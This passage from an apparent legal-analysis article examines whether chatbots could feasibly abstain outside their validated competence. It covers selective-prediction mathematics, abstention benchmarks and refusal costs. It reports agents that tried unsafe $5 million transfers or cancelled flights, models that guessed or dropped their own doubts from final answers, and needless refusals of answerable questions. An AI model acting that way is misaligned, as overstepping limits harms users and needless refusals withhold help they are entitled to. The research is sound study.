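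Developers name uses for general models when they promote them, which also weakens the claim that these models have no intended uses. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling out online forms, updating customer records and organizing calendars, and reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A customer who relied on it for one of these jobs could fairly say that the job was an intended use, and that OpenAI had measured how well the model did similar work.

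Developers publish limits as well. In describing scientific work with GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that the model can invent plausible citations or proofs and that "expert oversight remains essential". Usage policies can be more specific, such as OpenAI's 2025 rule against personalized medical advice without a licensed professional. When developers release a model, they also publish system cards that report safety tests and known weaknesses.

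None of these documents defines validated competence by itself. A usage policy may reflect legal caution more than test results. A notice about invented citations identifies a type of error but not the tasks where it is likely, and a domain evaluation provides a score but no passing threshold. Still, these documents make it hard for a developer to claim that it could not have described any of its model's limits.

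A court would only have to decide whether the task in dispute was within the model's validated competence, without defining the full limits of that competence. In the lamotrigine case, the woman's lawyers could ask the developer whether it had tested the model on withdrawal schedules, for what kinds of patients, against what standard, and how often the model had failed. If the developer had no answers, the task was outside the chatbot's validated competence.

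## The mathematics of answering only when confident

A developer that relies on a confidence threshold must decide how confident the system has to be before it answers. Researchers have studied this problem, known as selective prediction, since the late 1950s. Their methods let a developer calculate how many errors refusals prevent and how many correct answers they withhold. The methods can also support a guarantee on the error rate, provided that users ask the kinds of questions the developer tested.

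### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective predictor as two functions. The first, *f*, produces an answer to a question *x*. The second, *g*, decides whether the user sees it. If *g*(*x*) = 1 the system answers, and if *g*(*x*) = 0 it replies "don't know". Usually *g* just compares a confidence score with a threshold. Two quantities describe how well the system does:

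- Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, or φ = E[*g*(*x*)], where E means the average over all questions.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers, or R = E[ℓ(*x*)*g*(*x*)] / φ, where ℓ(*x*) is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 medication questions and checks every answer:

| Confidence score | Questions | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
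|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 7,920 | 80 | 1% |
| Low | 2,000 | 1,580 | 420 | 21% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

A chatbot that answers every question and gets 5% of them wrong has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 5%. If it refuses the questions on which its confidence score is low, its coverage might fall to 80% and its selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers, to 1%.

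Other thresholds would give other combinations of error rate and share of questions answered, and a graph of them is called a risk-coverage curve. If the confidence score is useful, the error rate falls quickly as the system refuses more questions. If the score is useless, refusing a fifth of the questions would still leave an error rate of 5%. A plaintiff who proposes a threshold as an alternative design could show jurors this curve, because each point on it is a possible design with a known share of answers lost.

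*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to balance risk against coverage, the share of questions a system answers. A developer can set the highest acceptable risk and have the system answer as many questions as possible within that limit, or set the coverage and make the risk as low as possible. A legal duty to refuse fits the first approach better, since the second lets the developer decide how many questions the system will answer before considering the risk.

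### Chow's rule

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. Let a right answer be worth *b*, let a wrong one cost *L*, and let a refusal be worth nothing either way. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, giving it is worth, on average,

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*L*

The system should answer when this amount is positive, which means when

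*q* > *L* / (*L* + *b*)

Chow's rule, which goes back to a 1970 paper, gives the confidence a system needs before it should answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

Researchers often set the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for refusing at *c*, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). The system then answers when *q* > 1 − *c*, which is the same rule with *c* = *b*/(*L* + *b*). The developer doesn't need an exact value of *q* for every question. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the developer only needs to know whether *q* is above 0.8. The system would answer at either 0.88 or 0.96.

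In the medication example, refusing the low-scoring questions prevents 420 errors and loses 1,580 right answers. As in the Hand formula, the lost answers are the burden and the prevented errors are the benefit. Refusing is worthwhile when 420*L* > 1,580*b*, or when *L* exceeds about 3.8*b*. The harm from a wrong withdrawal schedule that leads to a seizure and a broken hip almost certainly exceeds that threshold, but the harm from a wrong answer about whether to take a vitamin with food may not.

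A company can use the same mathematics to defend answering. If refusals lead some people to stop taking a drug at once, each refusal causes an average harm of *r*, and the threshold falls to (*L* − *r*)/(*L* + *b*). With *L* = 9*b* and *r* = 4*b*, it drops from 90% to 50%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that developers can assign meaningful values to *L* and *b* in many applications, and give the example of setting when an autopilot should disengage. They prefer to set a target error rate. Developers then don't have to state *L* and *b*, but anyone who chooses a target for medication questions is still judging how bad the errors are.

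Chow's rule also assumes that *q* is known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far from the true ones.

### Measuring confidence in free text

An image classifier gives each possible label a score, and the highest score can serve as its confidence. A chatbot writes whole paragraphs, so its developer needs another way to estimate *q*.

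One way to estimate a language model's confidence is to use token probabilities. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a probability of only 13%, even if every statement in it is correct. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) reports that token probabilities can work well on multiple-choice questions but are much less informative for long text.

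A developer can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it whether its answer is true and measuring the probability it assigns to the word "True". Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that earlier researchers found this less effective than comparing several answers. The confidence a model expresses in words may also be unreliable, since *I-CALM* (2026) notes that training on human feedback can make its language more overconfident.

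A system can estimate its confidence by answering the same question several times, with some randomness, and counting how many answers agree. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues took one answer from Google's Gemini Pro, generated ten more, and had the model judge how many matched the first. On a dataset with long answers, the system refused less often with this method than with token probabilities, while keeping errors within the same limit. On short answers, the two methods performed about equally well.

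Semantic entropy is a related measure. The system groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in group *i*. If ten samples all give the same tapering schedule in different words, H is 0. If they split evenly among five schedules, H is about 1.6. A high value shows that the model is unsure about the question, but the measure doesn't directly show whether any one of the schedules is good enough to give.

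Finally, a developer can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the model should answer. A deployer that rents a model over the internet usually cannot access that activity, so it would have to rely on repeated sampling or on a score the developer supplies.

Like other confidence checks, comparing samples cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time. Ten schedules can all agree even if the chatbot never asks about valproate.

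### Putting a guarantee on a threshold

The 1% error rate in the medication example is a test result, and the developer may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv provide a way to turn such a result into a guarantee:

1. Sort the test questions by confidence score.
2. Try a threshold in the middle and count the errors among the questions above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
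4. If this rate is above the target, raise the threshold. If it is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more questions. Repeat until the search ends.

In the third step, if *m* answers include *k* errors, the upper limit *p* is the solution of

Σ C(*m*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the *m* answers, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *p*)ᵐ = δ, the formula for a benchmark that a system passes without a failure. For 80 errors in 8,000 answers and δ = 5%, the limit is about 1.2%. The search may try up to 14 thresholds on 10,000 questions, so the method divides δ by 14, which raises the limit to about 1.3%. The developer could guarantee an error rate of at most about 1.3%, but not 1%.

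Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Their network mislabeled about 6.5% of the pictures when it had to label all of them. When set to keep its error rate to at most 1% with 99.9% confidence, it labeled 79% of a fresh set of pictures and got 0.9% of those wrong.

Conformal methods provide guarantees in a different way. The developer collects *n* calibration questions with known answers and picks the lowest threshold for which

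(wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

On average, the chance of a wrong answer to the next question is then at most α. The threshold in the medication example gives 81/10,001, or 0.81%, which meets a target of 1%.

However, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, who applied this method to language models, limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, including refused ones. A system that answered only 100 of the 10,000 questions and got 81 wrong would also have an error rate of 0.81%. Someone who relied on one of its answers would care much more that 81% of those answers were wrong. A lawyer reading a company's guarantee should therefore check which error rate it covers.

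*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for answering only when confident, with one guarantee on how often the model answers and another on how often those answers are right. On average across six datasets, 75.0% of the answers it gave were right, a higher rate than competing methods achieved. A mathematically sound guarantee can therefore still be far too weak for drug dosing.

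These guarantees also limit only the average error rate, not the rate for each type of task. Suppose 100 of the 8,000 high-scoring questions ask for withdrawal schedules, and these account for 40 of the 80 errors. The chatbot then gets 40% of the schedules wrong, even though its overall error rate is 1%.

### When users' questions differ from the test

All these guarantees require the test questions and the users' questions to come from the same source. In conformal methods, this assumption takes the form of exchangeability, which means that swapping users' questions with calibration questions would not change any of the probabilities. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it handles in use.

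Suppose the developer releases the chatbot, and 10,000 people ask it about their medication. Many of them take several drugs and mention only one, which rarely happened in the test. The model doesn't notice what is missing, so 8,000 questions still get a high score. This time, 400 of those answers are wrong:

| | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers given | 80 | 400 |
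| Selective risk | 1% | 5% |
| Answering pays as long as *L* is below | 99*b* | 19*b* |

The chatbot's error rate is now as high as it would have been in the test if it had answered every question. The developer would not learn this from the refusal rate, which hasn't changed. If an error does 50 times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering the high-scoring questions produced a net benefit of 3,920*b* in the test but does net harm of 12,400*b* in use.

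Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, measured how badly a guarantee can weaken when questions differ from those used to set it. They wanted models to stop working on questions that lacked necessary information, but rarely on questions that had an answer. They set the stopping thresholds on grade-school math problems. On similar problems, a probe wrongly stopped two models on 3% and 6% of the answerable ones. On two less similar collections, it wrongly stopped them on between 31% and 41%. A simpler rule, which counted phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the model's reasoning, wrongly stopped them on between 3% and 6% of the answerable problems in those collections.

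In that experiment, the shift led to needless refusals rather than wrong answers, and the damage depended heavily on which signal the researchers used. But the guarantee for the probe failed, and Xie and colleagues write that developers can almost never strictly satisfy exchangeability in practice.

This limits how much a guarantee can help a company in court. The guarantee is weakest for the kinds of questions the developer did not test, which are the ones outside the system's validated competence. A developer that set its threshold using exam questions about epilepsy could not rely on the guarantee to defend a schedule for a real patient. It could regain some protection by having doctors check a sample of real conversations after release and adjusting the threshold.

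### Detecting unfamiliar requests

A system could avoid this problem by recognizing unfamiliar questions and refusing them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this novelty rejection, which applies to questions that differ too much from the training data. The paper distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, which applies when the model cannot work out the right answer, sometimes because a necessary fact is missing.

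The lamotrigine request is ambiguous if the woman leaves out her other drugs, and more training data would not supply the missing fact. A question about a drug that came on the market last month would be novel. A developer can screen for novel questions by putting a separate filter in front of an existing model, without changing the model. But a familiar question can still lie outside validated competence. The training data may contain thousands of pages about lamotrigine even if nobody has tested the chatbot's schedules, so the filter would have to compare requests with the test questions rather than the training data.

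Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has theoretical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied when a system can learn to recognize inputs from categories missing from its training data. They identified a condition that any successful method must meet, and proved that in several situations no method can succeed. They add that some assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

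Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. Several negative results become positive if the amount of training data needed may vary from case to case, instead of having one limit that covers every case. These positive results are less helpful to a developer who must show in advance that it has collected enough data.

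Both papers concern classifiers, so they don't establish what a chatbot can detect. But no filter on any system can distinguish two identical messages, even if only one of the women who sent them takes valproate.

### Why models learn to guess

Even where a model could tell that it is unsure, its training may discourage it from saying so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers train and score models in ways that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *q* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper covers gave no credit for abstaining.

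Some errors start earlier, when the model learns from a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, a model's error rate at this stage should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. Medicine has more patterns to learn from than birthdays do, so this minimum may not apply to drug interactions.

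They propose that each test question state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *q* > *t*. This is Chow's rule with *b* = 1 and *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of their paper, shows how much the scoring matters. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when it judged its two answers inconsistent. Its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Abstaining therefore lowered its accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per error, its score rises from 0.43 to 0.52. If a company's records showed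 that it had rejected such a system to keep its accuracy score high, a plaintiff could argue that the missing refusals were a deliberate design choice.

The proposal is easier to apply to tests than to conversations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from an error, but consider this impractical because that harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. The woman who asks about lamotrigine will not state a confidence threshold, so the developer would have to set a high one for dosing questions in advance.

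Models can be trained to follow a stated confidence threshold, but this works much better on some subjects than on others. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to do this. The model met its accuracy targets almost exactly on three math tests, but fell short by an average of 37 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge.

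Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI. The company states in *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain." A plaintiff could use this statement to show that the safeguard was feasible, much as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* used the admission by Tesla's expert. OpenAI could reply that the statement covers only errors the model is unsure about, and that its chatbot was confident when it wrote the schedule.

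## Experiments on whether language models can abstain

A chatbot can refuse tasks beyond its competence only if the model, or the software around it, can identify them. Researchers study a closely related ability by giving language models questions they should not answer and counting how often they abstain. A model abstains when it gives no definite answer, for example by replying "I don't know" or asking for more information. The results are evidence of whether a safer chatbot was technically feasible. Their dates matter because an alternative design must have been possible when the company sold its product.

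### AbstentionBench

One of the largest tests dates from June 2025. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They identified six reasons to abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the developer trained the model.
- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
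- The background information lacks a necessary fact.
- The user's meaning is unclear.

In one example, a dog is prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and its owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. For three sets of math and science problems, the researchers deleted the information before each problem's final question and kept the original problems for comparison.

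The experiment covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A separate model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labeled. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Abstentions included replies that expressed uncertainty or added caveats, so a lawyer might call some of them warnings.

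Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on math and science. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. The researchers suspect that the training favors definite answers, which fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that developers reward guessing.

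They also found that both kinds of model abstained more often when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) described the situations that call for abstaining. This simple change was only a partial remedy, but it did not cause many more needless abstentions.

These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Both reasoning models in the main comparison were adapted from open models, and the results for o1, OpenAI's commercial reasoning model, were mixed when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in the test, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on the leading models of late 2026.

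### Newer models that decline more often

Reasoning models can decline to answer instead of guessing. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues compared two of OpenAI's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes as o4-mini's successor, declined about half. It answered correctly 2 percentage points less often than o4-mini and incorrectly 49 points less often. By Chow's rule, that trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good. The models may have differed in other ways, so a greater willingness to decline may not explain the whole improvement.

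Public leaderboards now report errors and abstentions separately. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields that include law and health. Models gain a point for each right answer, lose a point for each wrong one, and keep the same score when they decline to answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones.

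The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among questions a model did not get right. According to the newsletter karozieminski, this rate in spring 2026 was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, although the company had changed the questions in October.

A low hallucination rate can be misleading, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the best rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question.

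Looking at right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together is more informative. For AA-Omniscience, all three can be calculated from the hallucination rates and net scores in *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. Anthropic published a similar breakdown for Claude Mythos Preview on its own set of hard factual questions, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card.

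| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or unsure | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| SimpleQA, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| AA-Omniscience, spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| AA-Omniscience, spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 29% |
| AA-Omniscience, spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 30% |
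| Anthropic's hard questions, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 60% | 27% | 13% | 31% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

GPT-5.5 answered the most AA-Omniscience questions correctly of the three models, but it usually guessed when it didn't have the answer. A plaintiff could cite the other two models to argue that OpenAI had a feasible alternative. Comparing Opus with Gemini would help her less, because Opus declined many more questions but the answers it gave were no more reliable.

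### Whether models decline the right questions

A model that declines often may still decline the wrong questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in October 2026 with 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with another wrong answer in its place. Both versions also let the model abstain. An ideal model would never abstain on the first version and always abstain on the second.

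None of the eight models came close:

| Model | Abstained when the right answer was there | Abstained when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Fable and Astra. The gap between Sol and Astra suggests that one company's models can differ widely in how often they abstain. Making models abstain at the right time seems much harder than changing how often they abstain.

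No Arctic scientists checked the questions, which other models had written from published papers. If some answers in the key were wrong or unclear, abstaining on those questions was sensible. The tested models also had no access to the papers, so some of their abstentions were probably due to a lack of the information needed to answer.

The option to abstain may itself have encouraged abstention. Ling, Liu and colleagues tested this effect in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, later revised to cover 2026 models). They gave three small commercial models true-or-false logic problems, then added "Unknown" as a third choice. The models chose it for 34.5% of the problems on average, although every problem had a definite answer, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on the harder set of problems fell from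 62% to 23%.

The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that models may imitate abstention without being uncertain.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Without the extra option, the models got about 66% of the declined problems right, but random guessing would get 50%. If a model can solve a share *s* of the problems and guesses the rest, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.66, so *s* is about a third. The models may therefore have been unable to solve most of the problems they declined. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer. The effect nearly disappeared on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and it was much weaker in the larger versions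 of Google's Gemma models.

Even so, a lawyer should be careful with a demonstration in which a chatbot abstains because the expert offered it an "Unknown" option, since the woman who asked for a lamotrigine schedule did not offer her chatbot one.

### Agents that should stop before acting

Abstention is more urgent for agents because they can send money or delete files. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in simulated workplaces. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks, identical except for one change that made the second task unsafe or impossible. A model passed a pair only if it did the first task and declined or asked about the second, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero.

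In results from July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models handled 81% of the tasks they should have done and 59% of those they should have declined. They were no more cautious when a task would change something than when it only required a report. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not have enough money. Seven canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

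Models passed 67% of the pairs in which the second task lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% of those in which it contained conflicting evidence. Opus and Gemini recognized every missing tool in the pairs where they had done the ordinary task correctly. Of the problems tested, a missing tool is the closest to a competence boundary, because the system can't do the task however clearly the user describes it.

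The study stopped at GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so newer models may do better, though improvement isn't guaranteed. Claude and Gemini models became better at declining from one generation to the next, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at declining.

### Methods that could serve as alternative designs

Three methods from 2026 show what a plaintiff could propose and how many good answers each would cost.

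#### Training on one example

Models often identify a missing fact in their reasoning and answer anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on unanswerable questions. The model's reasoning identified the problem with the question in nearly four out of five cases, but the model still gave an unsupported answer in 43% of those cases.

Their method, from November 2026, has three steps:

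1. Make a copy of the model and instruct it, in two sentences, to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it is not.
2. Give the original model a problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the starting rate left out.
3. Adjust the original, ten times, so that the probabilities it assigns to each next token move toward those of the instructed copy.

The training needs no labeled answers. It minimizes Σ *p* ln(*p*/*p*′), averaged over the reply, where *p* is a token's probability in the original model and *p*′ is its probability in the instructed copy. The sum is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

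Li and Gu tested the trained model on 744 questions, of which 404 were unanswerable. The model correctly abstained on 86% of the unanswerable questions, up from 47%, or about 158 more questions. It answered 87.1% of the answerable questions correctly, down from 90.6%, or about 12 fewer. When Li and Gu put the starting rate back into the payphone problem and repeated the training, the improvement disappeared.

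The two-sentence instruction alone produced most of the improvement. It raised correct abstention to 75% and lowered the rate of right answers only slightly, from 90.6% to 90.3%. For the smallest model tested, it worked better than the training. A jury may find the instruction more persuasive than a new training method, because any developer can add two sentences to a system prompt. Neither approach helps when the model doesn't notice that anything is missing.

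#### A threshold outside the model

A developer can also use selective prediction instead of training a model to abstain. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) trained three open models to be more accurate, then added a confidence threshold. A developer can adjust this threshold to change how often the system answers, without retraining the model.

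Their results for Qwen3-8B on a set of trivia questions show what a stricter threshold costs:

| Share of questions answered | Error rate among answers | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 14.2% | 67 | 11 |
| 60% | 5.8% | 57 | 3.5 |
| 46% | 3.1% | 45 | 1.4 |

Moving from the first threshold to the second prevents 7.6 errors and loses about 10 right answers. Moving to the third prevents only 2 more errors and loses another 12 right answers. Each further reduction in errors loses more right answers, so a plaintiff would do better to propose a particular threshold than to demand the lowest possible error rate.

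How often refusals block right answers also depends on how the system measures confidence. Before the accuracy training, 59% of the answers it withheld using ordinary token probabilities were wrong, so about two in five refusals blocked a right answer. With semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, 85% of the withheld answers were wrong.

On average, the combined method made fewer errors than three methods that train a model to abstain, when all four answered the same share of questions. It beat the best of the three by 1.5 percentage points. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions were all factual, so the results may not hold for medical conversations with a much larger model.

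#### Specialized agents that explain a refusal

The method closest to refusing tasks outside a model's competence comes from the online-shopping company Shopify. Its assistant for merchants has a coordinator that passes each request to an agent, a smaller model that specializes in one kind of task. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two of these agents to decline a request for any of four reasons: it is ambiguous, it lacks information, it belongs with another agent, or it requires something the agent cannot do. The agent gives the coordinator the reason, so that the coordinator can send the merchant a question or pass the request elsewhere.

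For example, a merchant asked for a list of male customers aged 30 to 50, but the assistant could not filter by age or sex. The old agent searched for customers with tags such as "male" and found none, so the assistant told the merchant that no such customers existed. The new agent declined, and the assistant explained what it could search for instead.

Xie and colleagues at Shopify trained the agents on 13,853 real interactions, of which 1,086 called for abstention. Training raised the share of requests the agents handled correctly, including those they correctly declined, from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the prompt, without training, raised it to 70.5%. Instructions alone helped much less here than in the payphone study, perhaps because an agent has to learn what its own software can do.

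Experts also reviewed 2,000 requests from June 2026. They agreed with 93% of the new agents' refusals, so about 7% blocked something the agents could have done. The agents failed to decline 30% of the requests they should have declined. The agent that answers questions about sales figures was almost as accurate after the training, with 75.0% of its valid outputs correct, compared with 75.1% before.

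The training cost $3,293. The researchers estimated that having a separate model check every request would cost $9,000 per million requests. Costs would differ for a medical chatbot, but at that price a company could hardly argue that it couldn't afford the computing. It would have a better argument that refusals would deprive users of answers.

### Medicine, law and unfamiliar questions

The medical evidence is thin, but it mostly suggests that models abstain too little. For example, when Ling and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-nano medical licensing questions with an "Unknown" option, it declined 2.5% of them and got about 18% wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite declined only 1% but got only about 5% wrong. On questions like these, a more accurate model may prevent more harm than one that abstains more often.

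Licensing questions also supply the facts that a doctor needs, whereas patients leave them out. MediQ is more like a real conversation in this respect, and the models tested in AbstentionBench did worst on it. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence about chatbots from 2024 or early 2025 than about current ones.

Law has received less attention. AA-Omniscience includes legal questions, but its headline scores combine them with questions from other fields. Knowing a legal fact is also different from recognizing that a client's situation needs a lawyer.

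Studies of distribution shift have produced mixed results. Training Qwen3-4B on Li and Gu's payphone problem also taught it to abstain on history and graduate science questions, and correct abstention on the science set nearly tripled to 72.5%. But Li and Gu warn that longer training causes more needless abstention on hard science questions, where the model's lack of knowledge can look like missing information in the question. In Xie, Wang and colleagues' early-stopping experiment, a probe trained on grade-school math stopped far too often on less similar problems. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method will work on drug questions because it worked on trivia.

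### What the tests leave out

Several ways to make a system abstain existed before 2026. Zhang and colleagues cite work from these years:

- 2020: withholding an answer when a confidence score is below a threshold
- 2022: asking the model whether its own answer is true
- 2023: measuring semantic entropy
- 2024: training a model on examples in which the right reply is "I don't know"
- 2025: training a probe to predict whether an answer is correct

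AbstentionBench's system prompt, based on research from 2024, followed in June 2025. The Shopify method, one-example training, and the combination of accuracy training with a threshold all date from 2026.

A plaintiff suing over a chatbot sold in 2024 cannot establish feasibility with a method published in 2026. She could rely on older methods, but she would need evidence that they worked on a model like the defendant's. The best evidence would probably be a new experiment in which her expert adds a confidence check or an abstention prompt from 2024 to the model that injured her. The expert would need access to that model, which the company may have withdrawn. She might also argue that feasibility should be judged as of the day of her conversation, since a company can change an online chatbot's system prompt at any time. A court would have to decide whether each change counts as a new design.

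The tests' content is a bigger problem for her than their dates. Most of them concern whether a question has an answer or whether the model knows a fact. The request for a lamotrigine schedule has an answer, and the model may know the relevant facts. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score on AbstentionBench and still write her a schedule that nobody had shown it could write safely.

The missing-tool tasks in AgentAbstain and the "missing capability" category at Shopify come closer, because the agent has to decline a kind of task. But in both cases the limit depends on which functions the software has. A chatbot can always produce a dosing schedule, so the limit would have to come from its developer's list of validated tasks.

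An expert could test such a system by writing several hundred requests for personal withdrawal schedules, including some that looked like arithmetic, and mixing them with harmless questions about the same drugs. The test would give a jury the two error rates it needs to judge the design, which are the share of schedule requests that the chatbot fulfilled and the share of harmless questions that it refused.

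## Studies of what refusals cost users and what they prevent

An expert's test of several hundred withdrawal requests could show a jury how often a chatbot refuses, but not what happens to the people it turns away. A refusal prevents harm only if those people end up safer than they would have been with an answer. Let *h* be the average harm from answering. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of refused users who do a particular thing next (see a doctor, search the web, try another chatbot or carry on alone), and *h*ᵢ the average harm when they do it. Each refusal then prevents, on average,

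*h* − Σ *s*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

Medical studies provide some evidence about *h*. Researchers have measured much less about the other two quantities.

### AI on simulated patients

The most impressive results come from simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The system or physician had to choose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that multiple-choice tests can hide weaknesses such as settling on a diagnosis too soon.

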